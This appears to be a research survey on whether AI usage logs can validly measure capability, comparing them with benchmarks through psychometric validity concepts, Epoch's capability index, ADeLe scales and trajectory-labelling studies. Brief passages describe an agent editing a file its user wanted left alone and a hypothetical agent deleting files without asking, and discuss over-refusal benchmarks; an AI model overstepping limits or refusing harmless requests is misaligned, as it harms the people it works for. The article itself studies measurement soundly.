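# Validating usage logs as a measure of AI capability: agreement with benchmarks and prediction of unseen results

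## Usage logs, benchmarks and what it means to validate a measure

Developers, buyers and regulators usually find out what an AI system can do from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. AI systems also leave detailed records when people use them. A capability score computed from those records would be useful where a formal test is missing, out of date or too expensive to run. Whether such a score can stand in for a test is a measurement question that psychologists have studied for tests of people since the 1950s.

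In an invented but ordinary session, a developer who runs a web shop wants to fix a sales report that fails on the last day of each month. She opens a coding agent (a language model that can run commands and edit files) and describes the fault in two sentences. The agent reads six files, finds the function that computes month ends, edits it and runs the project's tests, two of which fail. It edits again, but at minute seven she interrupts with a correction because it has started rewriting a file she wants left alone. The agent undoes the change, fixes the function in a different place and reruns the tests, which pass. She accepts the edit at minute eleven and closes the window.

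The software has kept nearly all of this: every command and its result, the seconds each one took, the failed tests, the interruption, the wording of the correction, and the accepted edit. Records that software makes automatically while people use an AI system are called telemetry, or usage logs. The full ordered record of one agent run, with its messages, visible reasoning, tool calls and results, is a trajectory. The program around the model, which supplies its tools, instructions and limits, is the harness, and it affects the log considerably. If the harness had required permission before each edit, the same model and developer would have produced a log with more pauses and perhaps no interruption. The log doesn't show whether the fix was right. The tests passed, but if the report breaks again in February, that failure will be recorded in another session, if it is recorded at all.

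Now suppose evaluators run the same model on a coding benchmark made from similar bugs. They give every model the same copy of a project and the same description of the bug, then check its fix with the same hidden tests. The run also produces a trajectory, which the evaluators may keep, but they publish one mark per task and an average, say 71%. Some evaluators instead report a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. So the benchmark gives much less detail about the work than the log does, but unlike the log, it has tasks that no user picked and a known right answer for each.

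*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. Its example is GSM8K, an older set of grade-school word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches exactly. Psychologists call the phenomenon a construct, meaning the quality a measure is meant to capture, which nobody can observe directly. "Coding ability" is a construct, and the 71% may or may not reflect it.

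How far that number reaches beyond the tasks themselves depends on some statistical conditions, which Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, spell out. For a model f and n test items, each with an input x and a correct label y, the benchmark error is the average

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ scores the gap between the model's answer and the label. This average is a good estimate of the error on new items if the test items are independent of the model (nobody trained on them, for instance), if they are independent draws from one fixed population of tasks, and if there are enough of them. Weaker versions of these conditions will sometimes do.

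Usage logs easily meet the last condition, but the others are harder to meet. Users choose what to ask partly according to what they already think the model is good at. One heavy user can contribute hundreds of near-identical sessions, and the mix of requests shifts whenever a new model comes out. Logs also usually lack a y, so whoever scores them has to infer success from signs such as an accepted edit. Benchmarks have problems with independence too, because test questions leak into training data, which Bean and colleagues note happens even when developers act in good faith.

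### Reliability and the kinds of validity

Validating a measure means collecting evidence that its scores support the conclusions people want to draw from them. Part of that work is comparison with a criterion, an established measure or outcome against which to check the new one. For a score built from usage logs, the criterion will often be a benchmark. Five terms cover most of what there is to check:

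- Reliability is how far a measure gives the same result when repeated on comparable data. If a model's log score from the odd days of March differs widely from its score on the even days, the score is unreliable.
- Convergent validity is strong agreement between measures of the same construct, as when a log-based coding score ranks twenty models much as the coding benchmarks rank them.
- Discriminant validity is weaker agreement with measures of different constructs. The coding score should follow coding benchmarks more closely than it follows a test of medical knowledge.
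- Predictive validity is success in predicting results that were not used to build the measure: an analyst fits the score on nineteen models and forecasts the benchmark result of the twentieth.
- Incremental validity is the improvement in prediction beyond what is already known. Logs have it if they sharpen the forecast of someone who already has the model's release date and its scores on other tests.

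A measure can do well on some of these and badly on others. Discriminant validity is easy to forget, but it matters a lot for AI because newer and larger models tend to be better at nearly everything. A log score that reflected only how recent a model was would agree well with a coding benchmark, and about as well with the medical test.

Most of this vocabulary comes from psychological testing in the 1950s. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, considers how to validate a test when no single criterion is good enough. For example, nobody has a true reading of a person's anxiety to compare with a questionnaire. Cronbach and Meehl proposed working out what else should be true if the test measured what its makers said it did, then checking those predictions one by one. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added that agreement alone proves little,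 since two questionnaires may agree only because they use the same method. They wanted evidence of both convergence and discrimination, from a matrix of several traits each measured by several methods.

Later theorists stopped treating validity as a property of the instrument. On the argument-based account, which Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt for machine learning, the interpretation of a score is valid or invalid, not the test itself. They write this as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M and assumptions A together justify an inference I. On a rival account, a test is valid when the construct causes the scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two as compatible, since one describes what validity is and the other how to establish it. The argument-based account is more practical for usage logs because the same log score might support "this model is better than that one at routine web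 development" but not "this model can do a week of unsupervised engineering", depending on whether the assumptions behind each inference hold.

### What someone can do and what they usually do

An old distinction between two kinds of test gives reason to expect usage logs and benchmarks to disagree even when both are sound. In his textbook on testing, Cronbach separated tests of maximum performance, which show how well a person can do at their best, from tests of typical performance, which he said investigate "not what the person can do but what he does". In 1988, Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Lawrence Fogli applied the distinction to job performance in a study that closely resembles a comparison of usage logs with a benchmark.

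They studied supermarket cashiers. To measure typical performance, they used register records from normal work, which gave the average number of items each cashier scanned and entries each cashier voided per shift. To measure maximum performance, they timed the cashiers over several short observation periods and recorded their speed and accuracy. Both measures covered the same people doing the same job, and both were about as objective as measures of work get. But the two had little relation, so a cashier's rank in the timed test was a poor guide to their rank in normal work.

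Klehe and Anderson report in *Working Hard and Working Smart* that supervisors' ratings in the cashier study correlated more strongly with the cashiers' maximum speed and accuracy than with their typical speed and accuracy. They think this is unsurprising, since people work harder when the boss is watching, and that is mostly what the boss sees.

The cashier result is more extreme than most. Across studies of human workers, the pooled estimate of the correlation between typical and maximum performance is 0.42, so each accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the other. The correlation varies with task complexity, the type of performance measure and the study setting.

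Sackett and his co-authors explained the gap by motivation. People perform at their maximum when they know someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best, and have to keep it up only briefly. Nearly everyone tries hard under those conditions, so the remaining differences in performance mostly reflect ability. In ordinary work, nobody is obviously watching and shifts are long, so people also differ in how much effort they choose to make. Average performance over many shifts therefore reflects both ability and effort.

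For almost two decades researchers largely accepted this explanation without testing it directly, until Klehe and Anderson did so in 2007. They had 138 students spend an hour and a half looking up the prices of computer hardware on two retailers' websites. The task was so dull that eight other volunteers left. Between two periods under typical conditions, the students worked for five minutes under maximum conditions, with the experimenter present. Klehe and Anderson measured level of effort as task-related clicks per minute, which is essentially telemetry. Click rate correlated 0.41 and 0.44 with performance in the two typical periods, but only 0.21 in the maximum period. Scores on a test of relevant knowledge correlated 0.33 and 0.25 with performance in the typical periods and 0.50 in the maximum period.

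The results largely supported the theory, but motivation still mattered under observation, though less, and participants did not always work as intelligently as they could. A test taken under maximum conditions measures ability more cleanly than a day's work does, though other factors still affect the result.

The same experiment suggests why the cashiers' correlations were so low. Maximum performance here correlated 0.70 with typical performance before the observed stretch and 0.56 with typical performance after it, far higher than in the supermarkets. Everyone did one narrow task, in one sitting, with one scoring rule. Sackett later argued that a fair comparison needs two reliable measures of the same kind, equally specific and taken at the same time. *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008) quotes his complaint that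 field studies generally don't meet these conditions. Some of the disagreement between a log and a test may therefore come from poorly matched measurements rather than from a real difference between what a model can do and what it typically does.

Klehe and Latham tried to meet the conditions in a real setting. MBA students rated each other's teamwork on one 13-item scale, both for typical performance during the term and for a five-day period of maximum performance. Measures of ability predicted both sets of ratings, but measures of motivation predicted only the typical ones. In their earlier analysis of 79 students, structured interviews showed incremental validity, because they improved the prediction of typical performance even after accounting for maximum performance.

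The motivational explanation does not carry over directly to language models, since a model doesn't get bored. The nearest counterpart is elicitation, which covers the prompts, tools and effort that people use to bring out what a model can do. A careful evaluator may write detailed instructions, allow long reasoning and grant several attempts. The developer with the broken sales report typed two sentences and wanted a quick fix. Her log shows how the model performed under typical conditions, and it may understate what the model could have done.

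A usage log may also overstate what a model can do alone, because it often records a person and a model working together. Had the user not corrected the agent at minute seven, it might have wrecked a file and never found the right fix. Typical performance in logs can therefore exceed the model's unaided best. This rarely happens in the human studies, where a cashier works the register alone, and it makes the comparison harder to interpret.

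Not every benchmark measures maximum performance. Many allow one attempt with a standard prompt, which is closer to everyday use than to a model's limit. Bean and colleagues describe one evaluation in which repeated trials showed that the highest scores came from low-probability outputs, so the models could solve the tasks but were unlikely to. Whether that counts as maximum performance depends partly on the definition. Sackett later defined it as the level a person can produce on demand. By his own account, he could make seven free throws in ten when he concentrated, and a lucky run of ten would not have made ten his maximum. By that standard, one success in a hundred tries shows that a model can succeed, which is worth knowing if the task is dangerous, but it is weak evidence of what a user can count on.

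A weak correlation between log scores and benchmark scores might mean that the log score is a bad measure, or equally that it is a good measure of typical performance. In the second case, the log score is still useful, but it cannot replace a test of what the model can do.

### How often AI benchmarks are validated

A comparison with a criterion is only as good as the criterion, and the evidence on benchmarks is discouraging. Bean and colleagues examined how well the makers of language-model benchmarks justify their claims. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, covering most of the period from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small language model, cut them further to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed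 an old one. The reviewers coded every article using the same list of questions about the phenomenon, the task, the metric and the claims.

| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the phenomenon it measures | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Uses artificially constructed tasks, at least in part | 40.7% |
| Scores by exact match, at least in part | 81.3% |
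| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares itself with other benchmarks of similar phenomena | 35.2% |
| Includes a comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

Of the 78.2% of benchmarks that came with a definition of what they measure, 47.8% defined a contested phenomenon, meaning one with many possible definitions or no clear one. These make up over a third of the whole set, and another fifth or so had no definition at all. Two benchmarks for "reasoning" can define it differently, so a log score that agrees with one may well disagree with the other.

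The 53.4% is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because Bean and colleagues counted articles that presented any evidence of validity, including authors' suggestions that their design better captured what users intend. Only about a third of the articles compared their benchmark with others of similar phenomena, which is the comparison needed to assess convergent validity. The 16.0% may be the most awkward figure for anyone hoping to check usage logs against benchmarks. Without an estimate of uncertainty, we can't tell whether a two-point gap between models is real, so we can't tell whether a log score that reverses their order is wrong.

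The review's individual percentages are best taken as approximate, because agreement between reviewers was moderate. Two reviewers coded the same article in 46 cases, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The automated screening may also have dropped some relevant articles. The review covers only papers at leading conferences up to 2024, which leaves out benchmarks that AI companies released without formal peer review.

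## Stating the claim and choosing the benchmarks to check it against

Suppose a software company turns its usage logs into a coding score for each of fifteen models, and the scores correlate at 0.8 with a public coding benchmark. That would encourage a manager choosing between two agents for routine work, but it would be of little help in deciding whether to let one of them run overnight without supervision. The claim that "logs measure capability" covers both cases, and it is so vague that almost any positive correlation seems to support it. Claims about benchmarks are just as vague. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same as capabilities.

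Four narrower claims are easier to test. A ranking claim is that log scores put models in the right order. A level claim is that log scores show how hard a task a particular model can manage. A trend claim is that they track how capability changes over time. An absence claim is that they can show a model lacks some ability, which a regulator worried about a dangerous skill would want to know.

### The argument from a score to a conclusion

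In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Kane (1990), a specialist in educational testing, proposed a way to decide what evidence a claim needs. He wanted anyone who interprets a test score to write down every inference from the score to the conclusion and the assumptions behind each one. He called this the interpretive argument. The case for believing it is a separate validity argument, which should concentrate on the most doubtful assumptions.

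His example is an algebra test that a college uses to place new students in calculus or a remedial course. The college assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the right algebra reliably, and that the cutoff score is right. It also assumes, often without anyone noticing, that the remedial course works and that students who pass the test would gain little from that course. If the remedial course is useless, the placement system fails even if the algebra test is perfect.

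Kane warned that without guidance on which evidence matters, people choose whatever evidence is convenient and, in the worst case, treat one easily collected kind as a complete answer. For usage logs, the convenient evidence is a correlation with a public benchmark.

The chain for the coding score might start with an analyst counting an accepted edit as a success, which assumes that users notice bad fixes. She then treats the March sessions as a fair sample of similar sessions, and extends the result to coding tasks that nobody brought to the agent, such as those in the benchmark. Finally, the company picks an agent, assuming that success at coding is what it most needs from one. Kane calls the last three steps generalization, extrapolation and decision. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on testing, adds a scoring step before them. For logs, that step is often the weakest.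 Kane later compared the chain to the spans of a bridge. Freiesleben and Zezulka explain that one failing span can invalidate the conclusion even if the others remain intact.

### Evidence for each claim

The easiest claim to support is that usage logs rank models correctly. Log scores can be too high for every model and still put the models in the right order, so scoring mistakes do little harm as long as they affect all models alike. The usual evidence is a rank correlation, which compares two orderings and ignores the size of the gaps between scores. The comparison should include models of similar ability, because almost any measure can separate a 2023 model from a 2026 one.

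Results from image recognition are somewhat encouraging. When researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, an image-labelling benchmark, by the original procedure, existing models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images but kept their order. Freiesleben and Zezulka review this and similar studies and conclude that ImageNet supports claims about rankings much better than claims about error rates. But all of these studies compare one benchmark with another, and a usage log differs more from a benchmark than these benchmarks differ from each other.

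A level claim might be that an agent completes half of the coding tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Rank correlation can't support such a claim, since adding twenty points to every log score would leave the correlation unchanged. The analyst has to predict each model's level from the logs, measure the level separately and report the error in the same units, here hours. She also needs to know how hard the logged requests were and how much the users helped.

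A trend claim requires a scale that stays fixed while models, users and tasks change. If people bring harder work to better models, the share of successful sessions could stay at 80% through two years of rapid progress. One check is to keep an old model in service and score it again every month. Since the model hasn't changed, any change in its score beyond chance must come from the users, the harness or the scoring rule.

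Claims that a capability is absent are the hardest to support. If no model in the logs has done a task, perhaps nobody asked for it, or the people who asked gave up early. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a similar problem in sociology. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 submitted models tried to predict how teenagers' lives had turned out, using a 15-year survey of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that before concluding from such scores that life outcomes are unpredictable, researchers would have to show that the models were diverse enough, that the dataset was large enough and that the survey measured the relevant features.

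The equivalent for an AI system is evidence that skilled people tried many times to get the behaviour, using good tools. Ordinary logs rarely contain such evidence, so a benchmark run with strong elicitation is a better basis for claiming that a system lacks a capability. Logs can still refute that claim, because a single confirmed success is enough.

### Deciding in advance what should correlate with what

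Kane's approach starts from a score and evaluates the conclusions drawn from it. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, objects that it helps much less with defining a word like "reasoning". He prefers Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network, which sets out constructs, measurements and the relations that theory predicts between them. On this view, a construct gets its meaning from its place in the network. Researchers therefore don't have to show that reasoning exists as a thing inside the model, which the rival causal account of validity would require.

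Freiesleben recommends mapping how capabilities relate to each other before building any test. His example borrows the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, a hierarchy with narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning in the middle and a general factor at the top. Researchers would build a benchmark for each narrow task and define the reasoning score as a weighted average of the relevant ones. They would then check whether that score correlates with other capabilities as the map predicts, for instance positively with working memory and not at all with emotional intelligence. If the data and the map don't match, they would revise one or the other.

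A mismatch doesn't show whether the benchmark or the map is wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because most benchmarks get little validation. That seems reasonable for now, although someone who always blames the benchmark will never learn that the map is wrong. He also concedes that a theory of human abilities may not fit language models, but defends it as a starting point because people will read "reasoning" in its human sense whatever the researchers intend. The prediction that reasoning is independent of emotional intelligence looks doubtful for models, because their scores on very different capability tests tend to rise together.

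To apply this to logs, the analyst would write down her predictions before looking at any correlations. She might predict that the coding score from logs will correlate less with mathematics benchmarks than with coding benchmarks, and state by how much. She also needs log scores for more than one construct to find out whether logs separate constructs at all. She should check which parts of coding her users never ask about. Psychologists call such gaps construct underrepresentation, and Freiesleben considers it a central threat in current AI research, where people often choose data because it is available.

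### Fixed scales of difficulty

Another way to give scores a meaning is to fix the scales beforehand, as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) does with a method called ADeLe. *Nature* published the study on 1 April 2026 (Cambridge Judge Business School, *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, 2026).

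ADeLe rates how much each test question demands on 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual and how long the task is, which make a question harder without requiring more skill. For example, a question with ten simple additions is more error-prone than a question with one, but it requires no more mathematics. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks using written rubrics. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people, averaging 0.86 where 1 is perfect.

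A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions where no other demand is higher. Llama-3.1-405B, an open-weight model from 2024, had an ability of 4.3 on natural science and an average accuracy of 62% on the same questions. Zhou and colleagues point out that if someone repeated the hardest questions 500 times, the average would drop below 40% while the ability stayed at 4.3. A model's ability also doesn't depend on which other models are in the study, because the method calculates it from that model's results alone. Level and trend claims require a measure with both of these properties.

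Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another, because the tests require very different amounts of reasoning. It also reports that its method predicts success on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, which is better than traditional methods. The 88% figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the models succeeded overall, so the comparison with traditional methods is more informative.

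To use these scales on logs, an analyst would have to rate every request and then judge whether the model fulfilled it. Rating looks feasible because a language model can do it, although the difficulty of "make this page look nicer" depends on the user's files and tastes, which a rubric can't cover. The logs would also need to include many requests that the model fails. If users submit only requests they expect to work, the success rate never falls to 50%, and the analyst has to guess the difficulty at which it would. The first version of ADeLe handles only text, and Zhou and colleagues expect agents to need additional scales.

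### The Epoch Capabilities Index

While ADeLe splits ability into 18 numbers, the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical model behind it:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)).

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, α_b is the slope, or how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. When its capability is one unit higher, it scores 73% if the slope is 1 and 88% if the slope is 2. The 2025 paper estimated C_m, D_b and α_b by searching for the values that best reproduce 1,324 known scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that have no benchmark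 in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, November 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached a record 174 that month, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About a week later, Epoch's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2. In September 2026, Epoch found that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, a rate at which five points is about four months of progress.

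Ho and colleagues accept that a single number can't fully describe a model. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that involves images, Gemini models tended to do better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. But the number is still useful for predicting a model's time horizon. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of the models, then tested it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data.

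The index is a suitable criterion for checking logs when the claim is about rankings or trends in general capability. It is less useful for claims about the level of capability because, as Epoch AI notes, an index value has no meaning on its own. Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which are closer to what a specialised log score might measure. Anyone using an index value should record the date, because Epoch refits the whole model when new results arrive and old scores can shift slightly.

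One argument for using a single number is that benchmarks already agree closely. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (The methods note on the same page lists 15 benchmarks and gives the category medians in reverse order, apparently by mistake.) Some pairs had only five models in common, and two random orderings of five models correlate at 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. A wide spread of release dates also raises the correlations. Still, the gap of 0.11 between the category medians is small, which makes it hard to show that a log score measures coding in particular.

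### What 56 benchmarks measure

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested benchmark labels much more thoroughly. The team ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. They looked up what each benchmark's makers meant it to measure and grouped similar answers under one label. This gave four capability concepts (reasoning and knowledge among them) and seven safety concepts (such as bias and refusal). If the labels are meaningful, benchmarks with the same label should rank models more similarly than benchmarks with different labels.

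Desai and colleagues checked this first with rank correlations and then with individual questions. For the second check, they used a standard model from test theory, which gives each AI model an ability θ and each question a difficulty d, and sets the probability of a correct answer to σ(θ − d). For each suitable pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the results and predicted them twice, once using one ability per AI model for both benchmarks and once using a separate ability for each benchmark. They judged the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. If separate abilities hardly raise the AUC, the two benchmarks can be treated as measuring the same thing.

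Desai and colleagues left eight benchmarks out of the main analysis. Four were saturated, meaning the best model scored barely higher than the median one. On the other four, results depended on how answers were formatted. Model rankings on those four correlated at only 0.25 with the rankings from HELM, an older collection of benchmark results. HELM's prompts include worked examples, and Desai and colleagues' prompts do not. On ten other benchmarks that the two collections share, the correlation was 0.74. Both correlations are rough because the collections have only three models in common.

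| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two on knowledge | 0.002 |
| Two on reasoning | 0.016 |
| One on reasoning, one on knowledge | 0.011 |
| Two with the same capability label | 0.012 |
| Two with the same safety label | 0.032 |
| One on refusal, one on over-refusal | 0.062 |

Safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed. Many pairs of benchmarks for refusal, for bias or for the detection of unsafe content had correlations close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues suggest that a word like "bias" may cover several largely unrelated things, so they don't take the disagreement as proof that the benchmarks were poorly constructed.

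Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed with each other, but, except for summarization, they agreed about as well with benchmarks under other labels. Treating abilities as separate helped less for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark than for two reasoning benchmarks. Several groups of safety benchmarks, including those on ethics, also tracked capability more closely than they tracked each other. The method can still detect a real difference, as it did between refusal tests, which reward a model for turning down harmful requests, and over-refusal tests, which penalise it for turning down harmless ones. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

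Agreement between benchmarks sometimes depended more on how they were built than on their subject. Rankings for gender bias and racial bias on the same benchmark agreed better than rankings for gender bias on two different benchmarks. In a regression on the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When Desai and colleagues reduced format to two categories, scored by a language model or not, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

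Some individual benchmarks also seem to have the wrong label. One question in BBQ, a widely used bias test, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may be biased or just bad at reasoning. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. It is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

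The results held for models from before and after October 2024. But Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, which raises scores on everything, so they can't say how distinct reasoning and knowledge would look without it. They also included only single-turn tasks, leaving out the agent benchmarks that most resemble usage logs.

Suppose a log score correlates at 0.75 with a benchmark labeled a reasoning test. By Epoch's figures, any two capability benchmarks correlate roughly that strongly, so the result doesn't show that the logs measure reasoning. To show that, the log score would have to correlate clearly more strongly with several reasoning benchmarks than with several knowledge benchmarks. It may well fail to do so simply because existing benchmarks hardly separate reasoning from knowledge. In that case, the analyst should claim only that the logs reflect general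 capability. If a language model judges whether each session went well, the log score may also agree with judge-scored benchmarks partly because both rely on a judge.

### When a good score leaves the decision open

Even a score that measures the right thing may not be enough to determine the right action. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) gives an exact condition for when it is. Let E(s) be the evidence reported about a candidate s, and D(s) the right action, such as deploying it or not. The evidence determines the action only if D = φ ∘ E for some rule φ, which means that any two candidates with the same evidence must require the same action. The paper calls a set of candidates with identical evidence a fiber, and a fiber is mixed if its members require different actions.

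Two coding agents can both pass 71% of a benchmark even though one asks before deleting files and the other deletes them without asking. A company that wants to run an agent overnight should treat them differently, but the benchmark result doesn't distinguish them. Nothing calculated from the same evidence can, including a better average or a tighter confidence interval. The agents' trajectories might, if they record the deletions, which is a good reason to collect logs alongside benchmark scores.

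Mansouri and Arai tested the idea on toxicology, materials science, simple image classifiers and simulations. They didn't test language models, so their percentages don't carry over to language models, but the logic does. In the toxicology data, seven laboratory tests served as the evidence and an eighth as the decision. Of the fibers (groups of compounds with the same seven results), 97.9% were mixed, meaning their compounds differed on the eighth test. This figure overstates the problem, because one exception in a thousand makes a fiber mixed. Predicting the majority result in each fiber, which is the best possible rule based on the seven tests, was wrong for only 1.19% of compounds. But that rule still made 85% as many mistakes as predicting the most common result for every compound, so the seven tests added little.

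Their remedy is to act only where the evidence is enough to decide and to measure the missing quantity everywhere else. In one materials dataset, this cut wrong decisions from 20.3% to 0.128%. The rule allowed an immediate decision in only 2.46% of cases, so nearly all of the improvement came from measuring the missing quantity in the rest. By their calculation, this was worthwhile as long as one measurement cost less than about a fifth as much as a wrong decision.

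Similarly, log scores may not be enough to settle a decision. Two agents with equal acceptance rates may differ in how often users had to step in and correct them, so a company planning unsupervised use also needs to test the agents unsupervised in a safe environment.

### Choosing the criterion

Once the claim and the decision are on paper, the analyst can look for benchmarks that are capable of proving the claim wrong. A suitable one meets these conditions:

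- It is unsaturated for the models under comparison. Epoch calculates a model's score in a domain only if the model gets between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks there. Desai and colleagues also looked at the distance between the best model and the median one, which catches benchmarks where everyone bunches together.
- It is uncontaminated, meaning that none of the models trained on its questions. Private or newly written questions are safest. The analyst should also remove any sessions in which users pasted in benchmark questions, or the same items will end up on both sides of the comparison.
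- Its scores come from runs with known elicitation: the same prompts, tools, number of attempts and reasoning effort for every model, or at least a record of the differences. Scores gathered from several leaderboards often fail this test. Keeping the trajectories from the benchmark runs is worthwhile too, since they sometimes expose faulty scores.
- It comes with a benchmark of something different, preferably in the same scoring format so that format can't explain the result. For a coding score that could be a test of medical knowledge. The analyst should decide beforehand how much weaker the second correlation must be, and keep to that figure if the result disappoints her.

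## Turning logs into a reliable score for each model

To compare logs with the chosen benchmark, the analyst needs a score for each model. She first puts the records into a common format, removes broken runs and labels what the agent does at each step. She then turns the labels into features, such as the share of labels that mark planning, corrects the features for differences in task and harness, and averages them by model. She should check that these averages are reliable before comparing them with the benchmark.

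Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, did all of this with 345,667 trajectories. They were looking for something like personality, so their study is a good test of whether models can differ reliably in ways that have little to do with capability. They describe the trajectories as real-world, but the data come from 21 public benchmarks, which avoids the problem of users choosing the tasks.

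### Standardising the records and removing broken runs

Each source stores its runs differently, so Zhao and colleagues converted them all to one format, in which a step is a single call to the model together with its reasoning, message, tool calls and their results. They also gave each model, harness and task a single name, which is easy to get wrong. Their final table has separate rows for "claude-opus-4-5" and "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which are almost certainly the same model. This duplicate is an accidental test of the method, since the two rows should have similar scores. They differ by a tolerable 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations on five of the six final traits, but on the sixth the scores are 2.38 and −0.66.

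| Stage | Trajectories left |
|---|---|
| Collected | 345,667 |
| After removing unsuitable or broken records | 213,796 |
| After removing small groups and models with only one kind of task | 179,747 |
| After sampling at most 30 runs per group | 27,803 |

Each group is one model on one kind of task in one harness. The final sample covers 80 models, 50 harnesses and 12 kinds of task.

The removed records include 63,485 from models outside the study, mostly special fine-tuned versions, and 18,294 that gave a result but no trajectory. About 43,000 more had too few events or steps to label. Removing short runs would be risky for a capability score, because a run can be short when the harness crashes or when the model solves the problem in three steps. Newer models can also take fewer actions. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) reports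 an average of 24.4 actions per run for GPT-5.4 and 12.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 110 coding tasks. A minimum length could therefore remove more of the better model's successes. The analyst should at least compare how many runs each model loses.

The cap of 30 keeps labelling affordable and stops a few heavily tested combinations from outweighing the rest. The sample is still unbalanced, because two collections of runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, supply 51% of it. Where outcomes were available, Zhao and colleagues also balanced successful and failed runs within each group, which causes problems later.

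### From steps to features

Zhao and colleagues took their labels from *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which sorts what agents do into ten kinds of action, such as planning, reasoning, executing and evaluating, and 46 finer sub-actions. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, read each step along with the eight before it, picked out up to three short quotes and labelled each one. This produced about 1.9 million labelled quotes from 947,383 steps.

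| Family | Example | Number of features |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Share of all labels that are planning | 12 |
| Co-occurrence | How much more often than chance planning and evaluating share a step | 46 |
| Order | Probability that planning follows a step with evaluating | 103 |
| Position | Share of planning in the last third of the run | 50 |
| Language | Percentage of words that are "we" or similar | 107 |

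The language features come from LIWC-22, a program that counts words in grammatical and psychological categories. Before running it, Zhao and colleagues removed code, file paths and web links, which would have distorted the counts.

The order and position of an agent's actions can carry information that a simple count leaves out. Gao and colleagues compared 16 successful and 16 failed runs of one coding agent. Reflection, where the agent examines its own earlier work, made up about the same share of both groups' runs overall (9.8% and 9.1%). But in the final three turns, its share was 2.8% in the successful runs and 9.5% in the failed ones. With only 32 runs, this difference is tentative evidence.

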